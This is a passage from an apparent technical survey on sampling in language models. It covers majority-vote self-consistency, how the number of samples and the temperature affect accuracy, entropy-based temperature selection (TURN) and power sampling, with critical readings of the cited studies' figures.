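Voting helped little when LaMDA's worked examples contained only equations, raising its score from 5.0% to 6.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gain to length, since a short equation leaves little room for variety. UL2's results suggest a second explanation, which this experiment cannot rule out. When a model is right only 5% of the time, the correct answer is rarely its most common one, whatever form its reasoning takes.

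### How many samples, and how random

Wang and colleagues varied the temperature, the k in top-k and the p in top-p for PaLM on GSM8K to see whether the gain depended on their temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7. They report that it was robust to these changes. They also tried sampling 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 paths with LaMDA. Accuracy kept rising up to 40, but they suggest starting with 5 or 10, which in their experience gives most of the gain.

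UL2's results support that advice on AQuA but not on MultiArith. On AQuA, accuracy rose from 19.7% with one sample to 24.9% with five and 26.9% with 40, so five samples gave almost three-quarters of the improvement. On MultiArith, it rose from 9.5% with one sample to 11.3% with five, 12.3% with ten and 15.0% with 40, so ten samples gave only about half. Using 40 samples requires generating about 40 times as many tokens as using one.

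Later methods use fewer samples by stopping early. For example, Adaptive-Consistency, cited in Loo (2025), *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, stops sampling answers to a question once they converge. It used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy.

### Does voting still help stronger models?

Loo argues that self-consistency suited earlier models, which made frequent, unpredictable errors. The experiments used two Google models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash-Lite answered questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents, and from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Pro answered only MATH-500. Loo compared a single chain of thought with votes over 3, 5, 10, 15 and, for Flash-Lite only, 20 chains.

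On HotpotQA, Flash-Lite scored 0.4 points higher with 20 paths than with one, but used about 20 times as many tokens. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose until about ten paths, levelled off, and dropped slightly beyond 15. Pro's accuracy rose from 98% with one path to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15.

Someone paying by the token would stop at three paths, because further paths add few right answers. If Pro answers 1,000 questions at the reported accuracies, going from one path to three takes 2,000 extra paths and yields 12 more right answers, or about 170 paths per additional right answer. Going from three paths to 15 takes 12,000 extra paths and yields four more, or 3,000 paths per additional right answer.

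Loo's explanation for the small gains is less secure. Loo argues that a capable model's reasoning paths are nearly identical, so extra paths add no information and sometimes add errors, but never measured how much the paths differed. A simpler explanation for most of the data is that a model already right 98% of the time can gain only two points. Pro gained 1.6 of those points, cutting its error rate by four-fifths. That is a larger proportional cut than PaLM's in 2022, though Pro's gain may come from as few as four questions.

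The drop beyond 15 paths is weak evidence as well. Flash-Lite answered 250 questions, so 0.4 points is a single question, and Loo reports no repeated runs to show how much the score varies by chance. The theory also counts against the explanation, because a few stray errors cannot make a larger majority vote worse on a question that the model usually gets right. However, the experiment used a second model to read all the paths and pick the most consistent answer, rather than counting votes, and a third model to grade that answer. A model reading 20 solutions at once may make mistakes that a simple count would avoid. Counting the votes on the same samples would have shown whether the drop came from the samples or from the model choosing among them.

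*Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues, 2025) better shows the effect of voting when there is still room to improve. It compared a single chain of thought with a majority vote in models that take both images and text. The tests were MathVista, which covers mathematics with charts and figures, and MMMU, which has college-level questions from many subjects. The table shows how many percentage points the vote added.

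| Model | Gain on MathVista | Gain on MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +10.0 | +7.1 |
| Mulberry-8B | +8.5 | +1.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | +10.4 | −2.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | +2.4 | not tested |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not tested | +1.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.5 | +1.1 |

The first three are small open-weight models, and the other three are commercial. Gemini's result on MathVista fits the idea that strong models have little to gain from voting, since 84.8% of its single answers were already right. The published scores fit a test of 211 questions, in which case Gemini lost one question. GPT-4o mini fits the idea less well. Its single answers were right 65.9% of the time, within the 62% to 70% range of the three open models, but it gained only about a quarter as much from voting. Room for improvement is therefore not enough for a large gain. Ahmadpour and colleagues suggest that the open models'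 reasoning paths vary more, so more of their errors cancel out, but like Loo they did not measure the variation.

Ahmadpour and colleagues describe the gains on a third test, MMBench, as minimal. Most of its questions ask what is in an image and need little reasoning. Qwen's vote was within two questions of its direct answer in each of the 20 categories they list, but across all categories the vote got 140 of 162 questions right, against 132 for answering directly and 128 for a single chain of thought. Gemini's vote got 139 right and its single chain of thought 138. They point out that voting cannot help when the model has misread the image, because every path then starts from the same mistake.

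### Tasks where the samples varied and the vote did not help

Voting failed at finding errors in tables, although the samples clearly differed. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 4 Sonnet on 100 tables of real public data into which the test's makers had inserted typos, missing values and other errors. The model had to list the faulty cells. It was scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cells that are faulty) with recall (the share of faulty cells that it flags) and runs from 0 to 1.

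A single answer at temperature 0 scored 0.191. Single answers at temperature 0.7 averaged 0.187, and a majority vote over five of them scored 0.176. Most of the small drop from 0.191 to 0.176 therefore came from voting rather than the higher temperature. The vote scored lower than the average of its five samples on 62 of the 100 tables.

Lack of variety among the samples was not the cause. On average, two samples on the same table both flagged only 68% of the cells that either one flagged. The vote also did no better on tables where the samples differed most.

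The result arises because each cell is a separate yes-or-no question, and voting favors the answer the model gives more often. At temperature 0, the model's recall was 0.172, so it missed about five in six faulty cells. If it misses an error in most samples, voting makes it miss that error more consistently.

Parmar and colleagues got a much higher score, 0.465, by having a second copy of the model check each flagged cell against the table and challenge it. Both copies ran at temperature 0. This method used 28,558 tokens per table, compared with 12,519 for the five-sample vote, but it drew on evidence in the table that the vote counts lacked.

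Models fail differently on questions that need several facts. In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, Jourlin (2026) built a system that runs entirely on one consumer graphics card and tested it on 500 HotpotQA questions. A small model had failed on 181 of these, however much it was trained on such questions. Jourlin sampled five answers to each of the 181 from three other models at temperature 0.7, and repeated the experiment five times. Phi-4-Reasoning+ is a version of Phi-4 that writes long chains of thought.

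| Accuracy on the 181 questions (%) | One low-temperature answer | Vote of five, mean of five runs | At least one of five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17.7 | 21.7 | 33.5 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning+ | 16.6 | 16.7 | 30.9 |
| Phi-4 | 13.3 | 13.0 | 22.3 |

Compared with their own single answers, GPT-OSS gained 4 points from voting and the two Phi models gained practically nothing. Jourlin reports gains of 14 to 23 points, but calculates them as if all three models had scored zero on these questions before voting. In the first run, the reasoning model gained least (0.5 points, against 1.1 for Phi-4), but that difference disappears over five runs.

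The reasoning model's answers varied widely. On 61% of the questions its agreement rate was below 0.4, which with five samples means that no two answers matched. For GPT-OSS the figure was 13%. Advanced models can therefore give varied samples, at least on questions that are hard for them. But the variety did not help the vote. At least one of the five answers was right on 31% of the questions, but a right answer that appears once among four different wrong ones gets no more votes than they do.

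The scoring may have made this worse. Jourlin counts an answer as right only if it matches the reference after minor cleaning, and lists wordy answers among the common failures. If the vote also compares wording, two paths that name the same city in different ways count as votes for different answers.

On the full set of 500 questions, voting over three sampled answers raised Phi-4's accuracy from 46.2% to 48.2%, and voting over five raised it to 49.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the vote of three runs from 44% to 52%, so the first gain could be due to chance. At least one of the three samples was right on 56.8% of the questions, compared with 48.2% for the vote.

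### More variety among debating models

The clearest test of whether extra variety improves a vote changes only the temperature. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran such a test as a side experiment in *The Cost of Consensus*, a study of debate, in which copies of a model read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered each question, revised their answers in two further rounds and then voted. The researchers ran the experiment at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.7.

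They also ran two versions without debate. In one, each copy revised its own answer alone. In the other, which they call the noise condition, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems before revising. GSM-Hard has school word problems with large, unusual numbers, and MMLU-Hard has difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. All figures are percentages.

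| Measure | MMLU-Hard, 0.4 | MMLU-Hard, 0.7 | GSM-Hard, 0.4 | GSM-Hard, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the first round | 87.2 | 84.1 | 58.4 | 49.5 |
| At least one of ten right in the first round | 75.3 | 80.3 | 39.7 | 43.7 |
| Vote after debate | 60.7 | 61.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| Vote after revising alone | 66.7 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 60.7 |
| Vote after unrelated reasoning | 65.0 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 61.0 |

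As intended, the higher temperature made the first answers agree less, and at least one of the ten was right on 4 to 5 more questions in every hundred. But after debate, it raised the accuracy of the final vote by a point or less. The copies had adopted each other's answers, so they ended up agreeing nearly as much as at the lower temperature.

Without debate, accuracy on MMLU-Hard was about 7 points lower at the higher temperature, but Bertalanič and Fortuna report that no accuracy difference between the temperatures was statistically significant. With 100 questions and three runs per setting, each MMLU-Hard score has a margin of error of more than 5 points, so the experiment would miss a moderate gain or loss.

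Revision mattered much more than variety on GSM-Hard. In the first round at temperature 0.4, at least one of the ten answers was right on only 39.7% of the questions, so no vote over those answers could have scored higher. After each copy had revised its own answer alone in later rounds, the vote scored 61.0%.

The noise condition, in which a model reads unrelated reasoning, also adds randomness, and its effect varied sharply by model. For Qwen on GSM-Hard at the lower temperature, voting was slightly more accurate with noise than with revising alone (63.2% against 61.0%). For Llama-3.1-8B, noise made almost no difference (40.3% against 41.0%). For Ministral-3-8B, it cut accuracy from 48.3% to 31.3%. Bertalanič and Fortuna caution that the unrelated texts were coherent solutions to other problems, so Qwen may have benefited from picking up useful arithmetic habits rather than from the disturbance.

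### Votes across different models

Samples from one model share its gaps in knowledge, so an obvious remedy is to let different models vote. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, using 15 models and 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Each model answered once at temperature 0, without deliberate sampling, so all the variety comes from differences between the models.

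The vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5% alone, and Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 also scored higher than the vote. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, or 300, while the vote was right on about 257. The vote therefore missed about 43 questions that at least one model had answered correctly.

The reason is that the models made the same mistakes. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, any two would have matched a third of the time. The average may include questions that only one model got wrong, where agreement is automatically 100%, and this would inflate the 87% somewhat.

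The hardest questions suggest why the models make the same mistakes. On some, the right option was "both" or "none of the above", and the models tended to choose a concrete, plausible alternative. All 15 models missed one such question, about the composition of Congress. Other questions depended on a court ruling issued after the models' training or on a document that the question did not include. No method of sampling or combining the models could supply the missing text.

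Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true compared with the best model. But the 15 models averaged only 74.6% alone, so the vote was almost 10 points better than the average model and better than 11 of the 15. Voting across models is reasonable when you can't tell which model is best, but if you have a set of questions with known answers, it is better to find the strongest model and use it alone.

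Voting also did poorly with weaker models in Jourlin's experiments. On the 181 hard HotpotQA questions, a vote of eight models got 20 right, while the best of the eight got 32 right alone. At least one model was right on 57. These models disagreed too much for a vote to work, whereas the models in the law test agreed on the same wrong options.

Splitting the questions between two models, without a vote between them, did better. Jourlin sent a randomly chosen 45% of the 500 questions to GPT-OSS 20B and the rest to Phi-4, with five samples per question in both cases. Accuracy was 52.4%, compared with 49.6% when Phi-4 answered everything. GPT-OSS was the stronger model on the hard questions, and Jourlin does not report its accuracy on all 500 alone, so the gain may come from using a better model rather than from mixing two.

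## Experiments that vary the temperature

Temperature is the easiest source of randomness to study, because experimenters can change it without changing the model, the prompt or the questions. The best temperature depends on how many answers the model generates for each question and how the final answer is chosen from them.

### One answer per question

Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 100 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. They could include only models whose APIs let users set the temperature. Each model answered every question ten times at each temperature from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Average accuracy stayed almost level as the temperature rose. Most models declined slightly, but no change was statistically significant.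 The researchers also ran GPT-3.5 at temperatures above 1, where it quickly lost accuracy, became incoherent and scored zero at about 1.6. Renze and Guven recommended a temperature of 0 for problem solving because it makes results easier to reproduce and does not reduce accuracy.

This is good evidence against a large effect in these models but weak evidence against a small one. The researchers used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which assumes a separate set of questions for each temperature, but they used the same 100 questions at every temperature, and some were far harder than others. With 11 separate sets and no effect of temperature, the test statistic would average 10. It was below 4 for seven of the nine models, which suggests that the shared questions made the temperatures look more alike than they were.

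Temperature did affect results on individual questions. On a larger exam of 1,000 questions, GPT-3.5's results differed significantly between temperatures in two of ten subjects. At temperature 0, the model tended to get a question right in all ten attempts or in none, while at higher temperatures it tended to get a question right in some attempts and wrong in others. The gains on some questions roughly cancelled the losses on others.

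Later studies also mostly find that average accuracy changes little with temperature. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) sampled 1,024 answers per question from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at each of 12 temperatures up to 1.2. Average accuracy was nearly identical across temperatures on five tests of mathematics, programming and social reasoning. *LLM4Trust* (2026), which had models evaluate trust, also found no clear link between temperature and accuracy.

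Small models can lose much more accuracy at temperature 1, where they sample from their unmodified probabilities. In Karan and Du (2025), *Reasoning with Sampling*, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math got 49.6% of the MATH500 competition problems right at temperature 1 and 69.0% at a low temperature. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, lowering the temperature raised Phi-3.5-mini's score from 21.3% to 58.5%. A long solution requires sampling hundreds of tokens, so a model that gives a little probability to bad tokens at every step has many chances to pick one.

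*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared one answer from greedy decoding, which uses no randomness, with the average of eight samples at temperature 0.6. Across seven pairings of a model with a mathematics test, greedy decoding scored higher in five, sampling scored higher in one, and one was a tie. The largest gap was on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, where greedy decoding solved five (16.7%) and a sample solved three on average (10.0%). A gap of two problems in one greedy run is weak evidence, but none of these experiments gives a reason to expect more randomness to improve single answers.

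### Stable averages and unstable answers

A model's answers to the same question can vary more from run to run while its average accuracy stays the same. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025) had language models rate how innovative software updates were and how original the ideas in product reviews were. When the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5, Mistral Large's consistency across runs fell from 0.973 to 0.828 on one task and from 0.911 to 0.611 on the other, and its performance did not improve.

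The loss of stability varies by model and by type of decision. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured whether four models made the same decision to refuse or answer each of 876 prompts when the random numbers changed. The average stability score, which is 1 for a prompt that always gets the same decision, fell only from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose decision flipped rose from 5.1% to 23.6%. In *LLM4Trust*, the more accurate models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, were also more stable.

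This instability only hurts someone who wants one answer. Someone who samples many answers may benefit from it, because a vote or a checker helps only when the answers differ.

### The best temperature for many answers

Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, looked for the best temperature in two settings, drawing 256 samples per question at each temperature. In the first, 13 models answered 200 competition mathematics problems from MATH, and a vote among each model's samples chose the answer. In the second, 13 models wrote programs for 100 tasks from MBPP, and unit tests picked out a working program if there was one. Choosing the sample a checker scores highest is called best-of-N, and with a perfect checker such as these tests, its accuracy is pass@N.

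For a fixed number of samples, accuracy rose with temperature to a single peak and then declined. Accuracy varied little near the peak, so the researchers treated any temperature that gave a score within two percentage points of the best as good enough. This range was wide for several models. For a Mistral model tuned on mathematics, it ran from 0.5 to 1.5.

The best temperature rose with the number of samples, though slowly beyond 32. This may be because an answer with a narrow lead often loses a vote among few samples, so a low temperature works best there by putting the model's favorite answer far ahead. With many samples, a narrow lead can be enough to win, so a higher temperature can work better if it puts the right answer slightly ahead on more questions, even if each sample is less reliable.

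The best temperature also rose with how closely the model's training matched the task. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, it was lowest for the plain pretrained model, higher for the version tuned to follow instructions, and highest for a version tuned on mathematics problems. To test the pattern on more models, Du and colleagues needed a number for the distance between a model and a task. They used entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities for the next token are:

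H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy H is 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, but only 0.06 if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01. The researchers had each model write answers at temperature 0.5 and averaged the entropy over all tokens. A low average means that the model is usually sure of its next token, which they took as a sign that its training fitted the task. The correlation between average entropy and the best temperature was −0.895 on MATH and −0.777 on MBPP, so models whose training fitted the task better tended to do best at higher temperatures. The researchers suggest a temperature of about 0.9 to 1.1 for models tuned on the task and 0.5 to 0.7 for general ones.

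Part of this correlation may come from the size of the token scores. If tuning doubled all of a model's token scores and changed nothing else, the tuned model at temperature 2 would have the same probabilities as the original at temperature 1. Its entropy at temperature 0.5 would be lower than the original's and its best temperature twice as high, although it had learned nothing new about the task. So the correlation supports the practical advice more strongly than the explanation that well-matched models can explore more safely.

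### Finding the temperature from the entropy

Finding the best temperature by trial takes questions with known answers. Du and colleagues propose a method that does without them, which they call TURN (Turning Point Temperature Selection). It relies on the way entropy grows with temperature, slowly at first and then very fast. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a list of temperatures, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to a maximum.
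2. Pick a question at random and have the model write one answer at each temperature. Record the average entropy per token of each answer.
3. Repeat step 2 with more questions, average the entropies at each temperature, and take the logarithm of each average.
4. Find the first temperature at which the curve of logarithms changes from bending down to bending up. This is the entropy turning point.
5. Use that temperature for a majority vote, or add 0.1 for best-of-N.

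On a logarithmic curve, bending down means that entropy grows by a smaller percentage with each step, and bending up means that it grows by a larger one. Take these invented averages:

| Temperature | Average entropy | Growth since the previous temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 100% |

The percentage shrinks as the temperature rises to 0.8 and grows after that, so the turning point is 0.8. TURN would use a temperature of 0.8 for voting and 0.9 for best-of-N. The extra 0.1 is based on the 13 models' results on MATH, where the best temperature averaged 0.09 higher for best-of-N than for voting. Best-of-N needs only one good sample, so it can tolerate more bad ones.

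Du and colleagues tested whether flatter probabilities alone caused the sudden growth in entropy. They measured entropy at higher temperatures along a fixed text that the model had written greedily, and it stayed low. It jumped only when the model continued from its own high-temperature text, so the jump must come from the text getting worse.

They explain this with a simple simulation. At each step the model can choose among ten suitable tokens with scores around 0 and 30,000 unsuitable ones with a score of −10. If the suitable tokens all score exactly 0, the small probabilities of the unsuitable tokens add up to 0.2% at temperature 0.7 and 12% at temperature 1. Each unsuitable token also makes another more likely. In one version of the simulation, the error rate rises from 12% to 23% after one unsuitable token and to 40% after two in a row. A suitable token brings the rate back down, so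 the model recovers when errors are rare and fails to recover when they are common.

The turning point fell within the good range for 12 of the 13 models on MATH and 11 on MBPP. The next table shows the accuracy lost compared with each model's best temperature, in percentage points averaged over models.

| Temperature | MATH, vote | MBPP, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 22.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 10.7 |
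| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Chosen by TURN | 0.3 | 0.5 |

TURN beat the best fixed temperature on each test by only about half a percentage point, which on MATH is one question in 200. Very low temperatures reduced accuracy by much more than that, especially for best-of-N, because the samples repeat one another and leave the checker few different answers to choose from. The MATH experiments limited each draw to the 20 most probable tokens, which excludes most of the unsuitable ones. Without that limit, accuracy might have fallen more at high temperatures.

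### Success curves for single questions

Averaging over questions hides how each one responds to temperature. Orly and colleagues measured this with GPT-OSS 20B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, on tests of programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. For each question, they plotted how the chance that a single sample is correct varies with temperature.

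Nearly all the curves had one of two shapes. If greedy decoding solves the question, the curve starts at 1 and falls as the temperature rises. If greedy decoding fails, the curve starts at 0, climbs to a single peak and then falls. Both kinds of curve end near 0 because the model writes nonsense at very high temperatures. The researchers observed that each curve has only one peak, but they do not claim to have proved this for all models.

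Some questions that greedy decoding gets wrong are easy and need only a little randomness, so accuracy on them peaks very close to temperature 0. For example, suppose a wrong token's logit is only 0.02 higher than the right token's at one step, and the rest of the solution is straightforward. Greedy decoding fails every time. The chance of choosing the right token is 12% at temperature 0.01 and 40% at 0.05, and it approaches 50% as the temperature rises further. Beyond some temperature, mistakes at other steps reduce accuracy more than the better odds at this step increase it.

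Other questions need more randomness. In the earlier example, where four right paths compete with a wrong path that is slightly more likely than any one of them, a sample is most accurate at a temperature of about 0.6, where it is right 69% of the time.

Orly and colleagues define a question's hardness as the number of samples needed for a 63% chance of at least one success. This is roughly one divided by a single sample's success rate at the question's best temperature, so a question with a peak success rate of 0.10 has a hardness of about 9.5. They define a question's efficient range as the temperatures at which a sample has at least half of the peak success rate. Harder questions had narrower efficient ranges that overlapped less, but the ranges narrowed slowly, by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in hardness.

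### One temperature or several

If questions differ in their best temperatures, it may help to divide the samples among several temperatures, but this leaves fewer samples at the best temperature for any one question. Suppose two questions have different best temperatures, and we do not know which question needs which. With ten samples per question, we could draw five at each of these temperatures or all ten at a compromise temperature.

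Say that a sample at the right specialised temperature succeeds with probability 0.10 and one at the wrong temperature almost never does. Five useful samples then solve the question with probability 1 − 0.90⁵, or 41%. The result of sharing one temperature depends on how good the compromise is:

| Plan for ten samples | Success rate of a useful sample | Chance of solving the question |
|---|---|---|
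| Two specialised temperatures, five samples each | 0.10 | 41% |
| One shared temperature, ten samples | 0.04 | 34% |
| One shared temperature, ten samples | 0.06 | 46% |

Orly and colleagues prove that, when success rates are small, two specialised temperatures beat a shared one only if their success rate is more than twice as high, because the shared temperature gets twice as many samples. If each specialised temperature can also sometimes solve the other question, the required ratio is lower, falling from 2 to about 1.65 for bell-shaped success curves. With a shared success rate of 6%, such curves imply that the wrong specialised temperature succeeds about 1.3% of the time. This raises the specialised temperatures' overall chance of success from 41% to 45%, just short of the shared temperature's 46%.

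The real success curves overlapped enough for one temperature to do well. The researchers calculated the best division of samples among temperatures for each budget and compared it with simpler plans. Any single temperature used for all budgets trailed this ideal plan by about 10% at some budget. But when they chose a single temperature separately for each budget, most of the advantage of mixing disappeared.

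The number of samples matters so much because it determines which questions are sensitive to temperature. Suppose a poor temperature halves the success rate on every question. With ten samples, a question with a success rate of 0.6 at the good temperature is almost always solved at that temperature and 97% of the time at the poor one. A question with a rate of 0.001 is almost never solved at either. For a question with a rate of 0.1, the chance of solving it falls from 65% to 40%. The temperature should therefore suit questions that take, on average, about as many samples to solve as the tester plans to draw, and the tester need not know exactly how hard the other questions are.

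Wu and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about mixing temperatures. Using four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, they compared 1,024 samples at temperature 0.6 with a pool of samples from 13 temperatures between 0 and 1.2. The share of questions with at least one correct sample was 7.3 percentage points higher for the pool, averaged over five tests. The gain ranged from 0.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH500, where it already solved 97%, to 18 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on Hi-ToM, a multiple-choice test of reasoning about beliefs.

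The pool had about 12 times as many samples, so the 7.3 points reflect both the variety and the larger number of samples. To separate the two effects, the researchers drew 13,312 samples at a single temperature from the 4-billion-parameter model on the 2025 AIME. The extra samples solved no additional problems after the researchers excluded correct answers that GPT-5 judged to be lucky guesses. Mixing temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems. The comparison is fair, but it covers only one model, and the difference is only two problems.

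Their claim that some questions are solvable only at particular temperatures also rests on rare successes. On one problem, finding the number of zeros of sin(7π sin 5x), the model succeeded in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If the true success rate were 1 in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts at 0.9 would still fail 37% of the time. The smooth curves that Orly and colleagues measured suggest that a question gets gradually harder as the temperature moves away from the best one for that question, with no sharp boundary between solvable and unsolvable.

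Orly and colleagues compared the even split across temperatures with a single temperature tuned for the number of samples. The split did somewhat worse but never fell far behind, because some of its samples were always drawn near a good temperature. Mixing temperatures is therefore a sensible choice for someone who cannot tune the temperature in advance. Part of the 7.3-point gain probably arose because 0.6 was a default that had not been tuned for 1,024 samples.

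Wu and colleagues also reduce the computation needed for mixing temperatures by stopping early on easy questions. In each round, they sample one answer at each temperature, and they stop when the same answer has at least 80% of the votes at every temperature. Stopping early and dropping the lowest temperatures together cut the computation for the 8-billion-parameter model by 46% on average, while the share of questions solved fell from 76.0% to 75.8%.

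All of these comparisons score pass@N, and voting might not show the same gains. A vote over mixed temperatures returns the answer with the highest average probability across them, so unsuitable temperatures can make a wrong answer win.

### Sharpening whole paths

Lowering the temperature makes a model favor probable tokens, but not always probable texts. Karan and Du introduced power sampling, which aims to sample from what they call the power distribution. This distribution raises the probability of each whole text to a power, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With a power of 4, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Temperature applies the same power to each token's probability separately, without accounting for how the text will continue.

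A variant of their two-token example shows the difference. Suppose a model writes AB with probability 0.40, BA with 0.30 and BB with 0.30. The most probable text is AB, but the most probable first token is B, with probability 0.60.

| Method | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Power of 2 on whole texts | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
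| Temperature 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Power of 4 on whole texts | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

At a lower temperature, the model chooses B first more often, so it less often writes its most probable text, which starts with A. The power distribution accounts for the fact that B leads to two less probable texts and A to one more probable text.

Nobody can calculate the power distribution exactly, because rescaling requires the probabilities of all possible texts. Karan and Du approximate it with a standard statistical procedure, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

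1. Have the model write a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and have the model rewrite everything after it.
3. Keep the new version with probability min(1, (p_new / p_old)⁴ × q_old / q_new), and otherwise keep the old one. Here p is the text's probability under the unmodified model. The factor q is the chance that the rewriting step would produce that version, and it corrects for that step's own preferences.
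4. After ten rounds of rewriting, add the next block and repeat until the answer ends.

They compared single answers from this method with sampling at temperature 1, sampling at a low temperature, and a version of each model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test and model | Temperature 1 | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
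|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| MATH500, Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval, Phi-3.5-mini | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Lowering the temperature alone gave 60% to 80% of the total gain in every row. Power sampling added another 3 to 15 points, but Karan and Du estimate that it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. They did not compare it with a vote over nine ordinary answers, which would use about the same number of tokens. A later method, *Power-SMC* (2026), keeps many partial texts in parallel and is 7 to 40 times faster. It matched or beat the original procedure in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test.

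The gains may have little to do with the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that these procedures do not come close to sampling from it with realistic amounts of computation. In one run of Power-SMC with 64 parallel texts, the final texts came from only six distinct beginnings. A much simpler method, which keeps and copies the most probable partial texts at regular intervals, largely reproduced the gains. They then trained a model to follow the power distribution much more faithfully. Its accuracy gains were noisy, and it beat low-temperature sampling only where the original model was already fairly good at the task. They conclude that the benefit comes from selecting texts to which the model assigns high probability.

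The gains also shrink on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues used the same procedure with the same power of 4 but allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens. On MATH-500, the procedure scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than sampling at temperature 0.6. On the AIME, it had no consistent advantage over ordinary sampling or greedy decoding. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated text is highly predictable, so a method that favors probable text can get stuck in it.

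Sampling answers with less randomness can also make a vote over them less accurate. Yang and colleagues found that power sampling lowered voted accuracy in seven of nine pairings of a model with a test, even where it made correct paths more probable. They also found that the same power has very different effects on different questions. If one path is 1.6 times as probable as another, a power of 4 multiplies that ratio by 4.1. If it is 150 times as probable, the same power multiplies the ratio by about 3 million, and nearly all the samples follow one path. Their fix ranks the paths within each question and limits the extra weight that the top ones receive. With the same number of samples, it scored higher than a plain vote.

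Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, apply the power to final answers instead of paths. They add up the probabilities of all the paths that reach an answer, then sharpen the totals. If BA and BB in the two-token example give the same answer, that answer has a probability of 0.60. Sharpening the total with a power of 2 increases this to 0.69, while sharpening the paths separately would lower it to 0.53. Arzhantsev and colleagues report better results than standard power sampling on mathematics and programming, in a small fraction of the time. As the power increases, their method comes closer to a majority vote over unlimited samples.

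## Where sampled reasoning paths separate

Temperature changes the odds at every token, but some tokens affect the answer far more than others. One draw may only replace "so" with "thus", while another starts a calculation that leads to a different answer. If a few draws decide most outcomes, randomness helps only at those points, and anyone who knew the best token there could insert it instead of sampling. Researchers look for these points by resampling from partway along a path.

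### Resampling from a fixed point

The method has four steps:

1. Take one finished reasoning path.
2. Cut it at some point and keep only the text before the cut.
3. Have the model write many new continuations of that text, and count how often each final answer appears.
4. Move the cut along by a token or a sentence and repeat, looking for places where the counts change sharply.

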